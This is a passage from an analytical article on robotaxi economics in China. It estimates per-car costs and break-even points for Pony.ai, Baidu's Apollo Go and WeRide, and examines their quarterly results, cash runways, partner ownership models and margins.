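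| Net fares | 299 | Published |
| Depreciation | 126 | 230,000 yuan over an assumed five years |
| Charging | 36 | 36 kWh at 1 yuan |
| Remote staff | 30 | One person per 30 cars, three shifts at 300 yuan |
| Insurance | 14 | 5,000 yuan a year |
| Cleaning and ground staff | 40 | Guess |
| Maintenance | 25 | Guess |
| Parking and network | 20 | Guess |
| Surplus | 8 | |

Charging and maintenance costs rise with the number of rides, but the other costs don't. The next table keeps the fare at 13 yuan and varies the number of rides and the life of the car.

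| Rides per day | Car lasts 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −159 yuan | −75 yuan | −28 yuan |
| 23 | −76 yuan | 8 yuan | 55 yuan |
| 30 | −4 yuan | 80 yuan | Beyond the design life |

Chen and Lu reported that Pony.ai's commercial cars averaged roughly 15 rides a day in mid-2025. At that rate, the example car loses money even if it lasts eight years. At 30 rides a day, it would drive about 760,000 km in eight years, well past its design life of 600,000 km, so a company can't assume that its cars will be both very busy and very long-lived.

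A car can also become obsolete before it wears out. Pony.ai was still running fifth- and sixth-generation cars commercially in 2025 when the seventh generation arrived. If an eighth generation is much cheaper to run or drives much better, the company may want to retire the seventh early, and the three-year column would then be more accurate.

The fare matters as much as the number of rides. Shenzhen's record day brought in 95 yuan more than the Guangzhou average. Two extra orders at the Guangzhou fare of 13 yuan account for only 26 yuan of that, and the rest came from earning more per order. Wallstreetcn's *The Other Side of Pony AI's Commercialization Push* (2026) drew attention to the company's short trips, and 13 yuan is a short-trip fare. The longer journeys now possible across Guangzhou should therefore help, as long as the cars don't drive back empty.

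### Baidu's claim for Wuhan

Baidu set earlier and more ambitious targets than Pony.ai. In May 2024 it said that Apollo Go aimed to break even in Wuhan by the end of that year and make a profit in 2025. It later said that its cars there had broken even individually, which does not mean the business as a whole is profitable. Baidu is not known to have published a breakdown of fares and costs comparable with Pony.ai's, so its claim is harder to check.

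Breaking even is also harder in Wuhan if fares are lower there. With fares 30 percent below Guangzhou's, the example car would need 36 rides a day instead of 23. Baidu could have broken even with fewer rides if its cars or staff cost less, but it would have to publish the figures to show this.

The stoppage left the cars' finances worse than they were before 31 March 2026. An idle car in the example still costs 140 yuan a day in depreciation and insurance, or about 17,000 yuan over four months. At a surplus of 8 yuan a day, the car would need nearly six years to earn that back, which is longer than its assumed life. A car that barely breaks even can't absorb a long suspension, and an estimate based on two good weeks leaves out that risk.

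### Why 467 yuan a day isn't fare income

Pony.ai reported revenue of 299 million yuan ($44.6 million) for the third quarter of 2026, including 119 million from robotaxis. Dividing the 119 million by 2,768 cars and 92 days gives about 467 yuan per car per day. This figure isn't comparable with the 299 yuan in Guangzhou.

Pony.ai had 1,975 cars at the end of June, according to AutoTechInsight (2026), so it didn't have 2,768 for the whole quarter. Using an average of about 2,370 cars raises the result to 545 yuan, well above even Shenzhen's record. Passengers can't have paid that much on average, and most of the difference comes from cars that Pony.ai sold to its partners.

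Pony.ai's results don't separate car sales from fares, so robotaxi service revenue can only be roughly estimated. The company's service revenue was $25.2 million across all its businesses, and its trucks brought in $18.0 million. Robotaxi services therefore brought in about $7.2 million, if all the truck revenue was for services and none of the service revenue came from the company's third business, which mainly sells computers for other machines. That is roughly 220 yuan per car per day, including any licence fees.

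So the fleet as a whole probably earned less per car than the 299 yuan at which Guangzhou broke even. This doesn't disprove the Guangzhou claim, because many of the cars were new, testing or waiting for permits, and partners may have kept the fares from their cars. But a result for busy cars in one city is weak evidence about the average car. The nearly 400 percent growth in fares also started from a low base. If fares were at most $7.2 million this year, they were under $1.5 million in the same quarter of 2025.

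### How far break-even is from profit

Pony.ai had an operating loss of $68.7 million in the quarter, only $1 million less than a year earlier. Its operating expenses were $76.6 million, including $60.1 million for research and development.

If every car earned 47 yuan a day after its own costs, as in the example based on Shenzhen's February fares, Pony.ai would need about 119,000 cars to cover those expenses from robotaxis alone. At the March record, it would need about 57,000.

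The net loss of $136.3 million includes a fall in the value of financial investments, and Pony.ai attributed its first quarterly net profit, announced at the end of 2025, mainly to investment gains. The operating result is therefore a better measure of the taxi business in both quarters.

Pony.ai had $1,154 million in cash and similar assets at the end of September and used $78.2 million on operations and capital spending in the quarter, so it could continue for nearly four years at that rate. S&P Global (2025) reported that analysts in November 2025 expected the company to become profitable by 2029 and forecast robotaxi revenue of $38 million for 2026. Pony.ai reached that revenue in nine months, though with the help of car sales. The analysts' forecast of $2.6 billion in total revenue by 2030 will be much harder to reach, since the company's total for those nine months was $115 million.

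### WeRide's foreign revenue

WeRide's robotaxi revenue was slightly over 100 million yuan in the same quarter. If it had about 2,000 robotaxis on average, it earned around 540 yuan per car per day, almost the same as Pony.ai's 545. The similarity is a coincidence, because WeRide earned more than 90 percent of that revenue abroad.

If WeRide's roughly 500 cars in the Middle East earned all of its foreign revenue, each brought in nearly 2,000 yuan a day. But some of its foreign cars are elsewhere, and the revenue may again include vehicle sales. Just Auto's *WeRide narrows Q3 losses* reported that product revenue grew in 2025 mainly because of robotaxi and minibus sales. Selling 200 cars at 230,000 yuan each (invented figures) would account for about half of the 90 million yuan in foreign revenue.

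Higher fares abroad would help both companies a great deal. At three times the Guangzhou fare, the example car would break even with seven rides a day, or with 13 if all its fixed costs doubled. Peng told investors in March that Chinese fares are low by comparison and that he expects better margins abroad. Doubling the fixed costs is a reasonable precaution because a small foreign fleet has to pay local wages and can't spread the cost of its depot and remote staff over hundreds of cars.

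WeRide says its Guangzhou cars have reached break-even too, at an average of 21 orders a day. 凤凰网财经's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose the profit or loss per car. With the example's costs and fares, 21 orders would leave a loss of 13 yuan, so small differences in either would determine whether the cars break even.

WeRide's total loss barely changed from a year earlier, at 310 million yuan. Employees left, and the company reversed costs it had already recorded for their shares, which reduced the loss. Without share-based pay and changes in the value of investments, the loss grew by 22 percent to 337 million yuan. Research and development cost 465 million yuan, or 1.45 times revenue, even though WeRide had begun to spread the cost of its data-centre equipment over six years, which lowered the quarterly charge.

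WeRide's finance chief said that its 4.66 billion yuan of cash would last more than four years. That is true if the company uses cash at the rate of its quarterly loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which was 246 million yuan. But 凤凰网财经 calculated that cash and similar assets fell by about 2.47 billion yuan in nine months, a pace that would use up the rest in 17 months. One-off investments could explain part of the fall. WeRide needs to say what they were, because raising more money by selling shares would be expensive. Its American shares had lost about two-thirds of their value since the end of 2025.

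### When a partner owns the car

Both companies now want others to buy the cars. At Pony.ai, a partner pays for the car, a ride-hailing platform finds the passengers, and a local company cleans, charges and repairs the car. Pony.ai supplies the driving system and receives either a share of the revenue or a licence fee, as Leo Wang explained in November. It planned for partners to pay for nearly half of the cars it would add in 2026.

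Judging by Pony.ai's accounts, partners already seem to be paying for many of its robotaxis. The fleet grew by 793 cars in the third quarter, which would cost about $27 million at 230,000 yuan each, while the company's entire capital spending was $17.7 million.

The table shows who loses when demand falls. It uses the February fares from Shenzhen, the example's costs, and an invented fee of 10 percent of revenue at 23 rides. All amounts are in yuan per car per day.

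| | 23 rides | 15 rides |
|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai owns the car: Pony.ai's result | 47 | −49 |
| Partner owns it and shares revenue: Pony.ai's fee | 34 | 22 |
| Partner's result | 13 | −71 |
| Partner owns it and pays a fixed fee: Pony.ai's fee | 34 | 34 |
| Partner's result | 13 | −83 |

The partner bears most of the immediate loss, or all of it if the fee is fixed. At Guangzhou's 299 yuan a day, the partner would lose money even with 23 rides, because the car earns only 8 yuan before the fee. A car that breaks even for Pony.ai may therefore be a bad purchase for the partner.

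But a disappointed partner won't order more cars and may stop using the ones it has. As 虎嗅网 argues, the technology company can transfer the risk of owning the vehicles but still bears the risk of weak demand. The company would lose new sales and later fees at the same time, possibly a year after reporting excellent growth.

Pony.ai's main buyer so far is Toyota, which has committed to 1,000 cars. But Toyota also helps build the cars and is, according to Peng, Pony.ai's largest strategic shareholder, so it has reasons to buy them beyond the fares. A second order from an ordinary taxi company that had run its first batch for a year would be much better evidence that the cars pay for themselves.

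### Whether margins will improve

The companies argue that revenue will grow much faster than costs. Pony.ai's third-quarter revenue rose 75 percent while its operating expenses rose 3 percent. The company expects cheaper driving kits and lower insurance premiums. It also says that more cars in a city mean shorter waits, which attract more passengers to each car. Pony.ai's Lou Tiancheng says that 100 robotaxis need only three people for daily operations, although 虎嗅网 notes that the company hasn't fully explained which jobs this covers. Licence fees should help too, because the partner pays for the car.

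So far, little of this has shown up in Pony.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells. The margin was 17.8 percent in the third quarter, down from 18.4 percent a year earlier, even though robotaxis grew from 26 to 40 percent of revenue. At a 17.8 percent margin, Pony.ai would need about $386 million in extra revenue a quarter, nearly nine times its current quarterly revenue, to eliminate its operating loss, assuming it spent no more on research or head office. At WeRide's margin of 43 percent, Pony.ai would need about $160 million in extra revenue.

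Pony.ai would reply that car sales are holding its margin down and that the fees will come later. That is plausible, since a company is paid once for a car but collects fees for years. But the waiting-time argument holds only while passengers outnumber the available cars. Once waits are short, another thousand robotaxis from Pony.ai, WeRide or Baidu will mostly spread the same rides over more cars, and Uber and the other platforms can make the suppliers compete for their business. The most useful figure over the next few years would be orders per car in Guangzhou as Pony.ai and WeRide, which both claim to break even there, expand their fleets.
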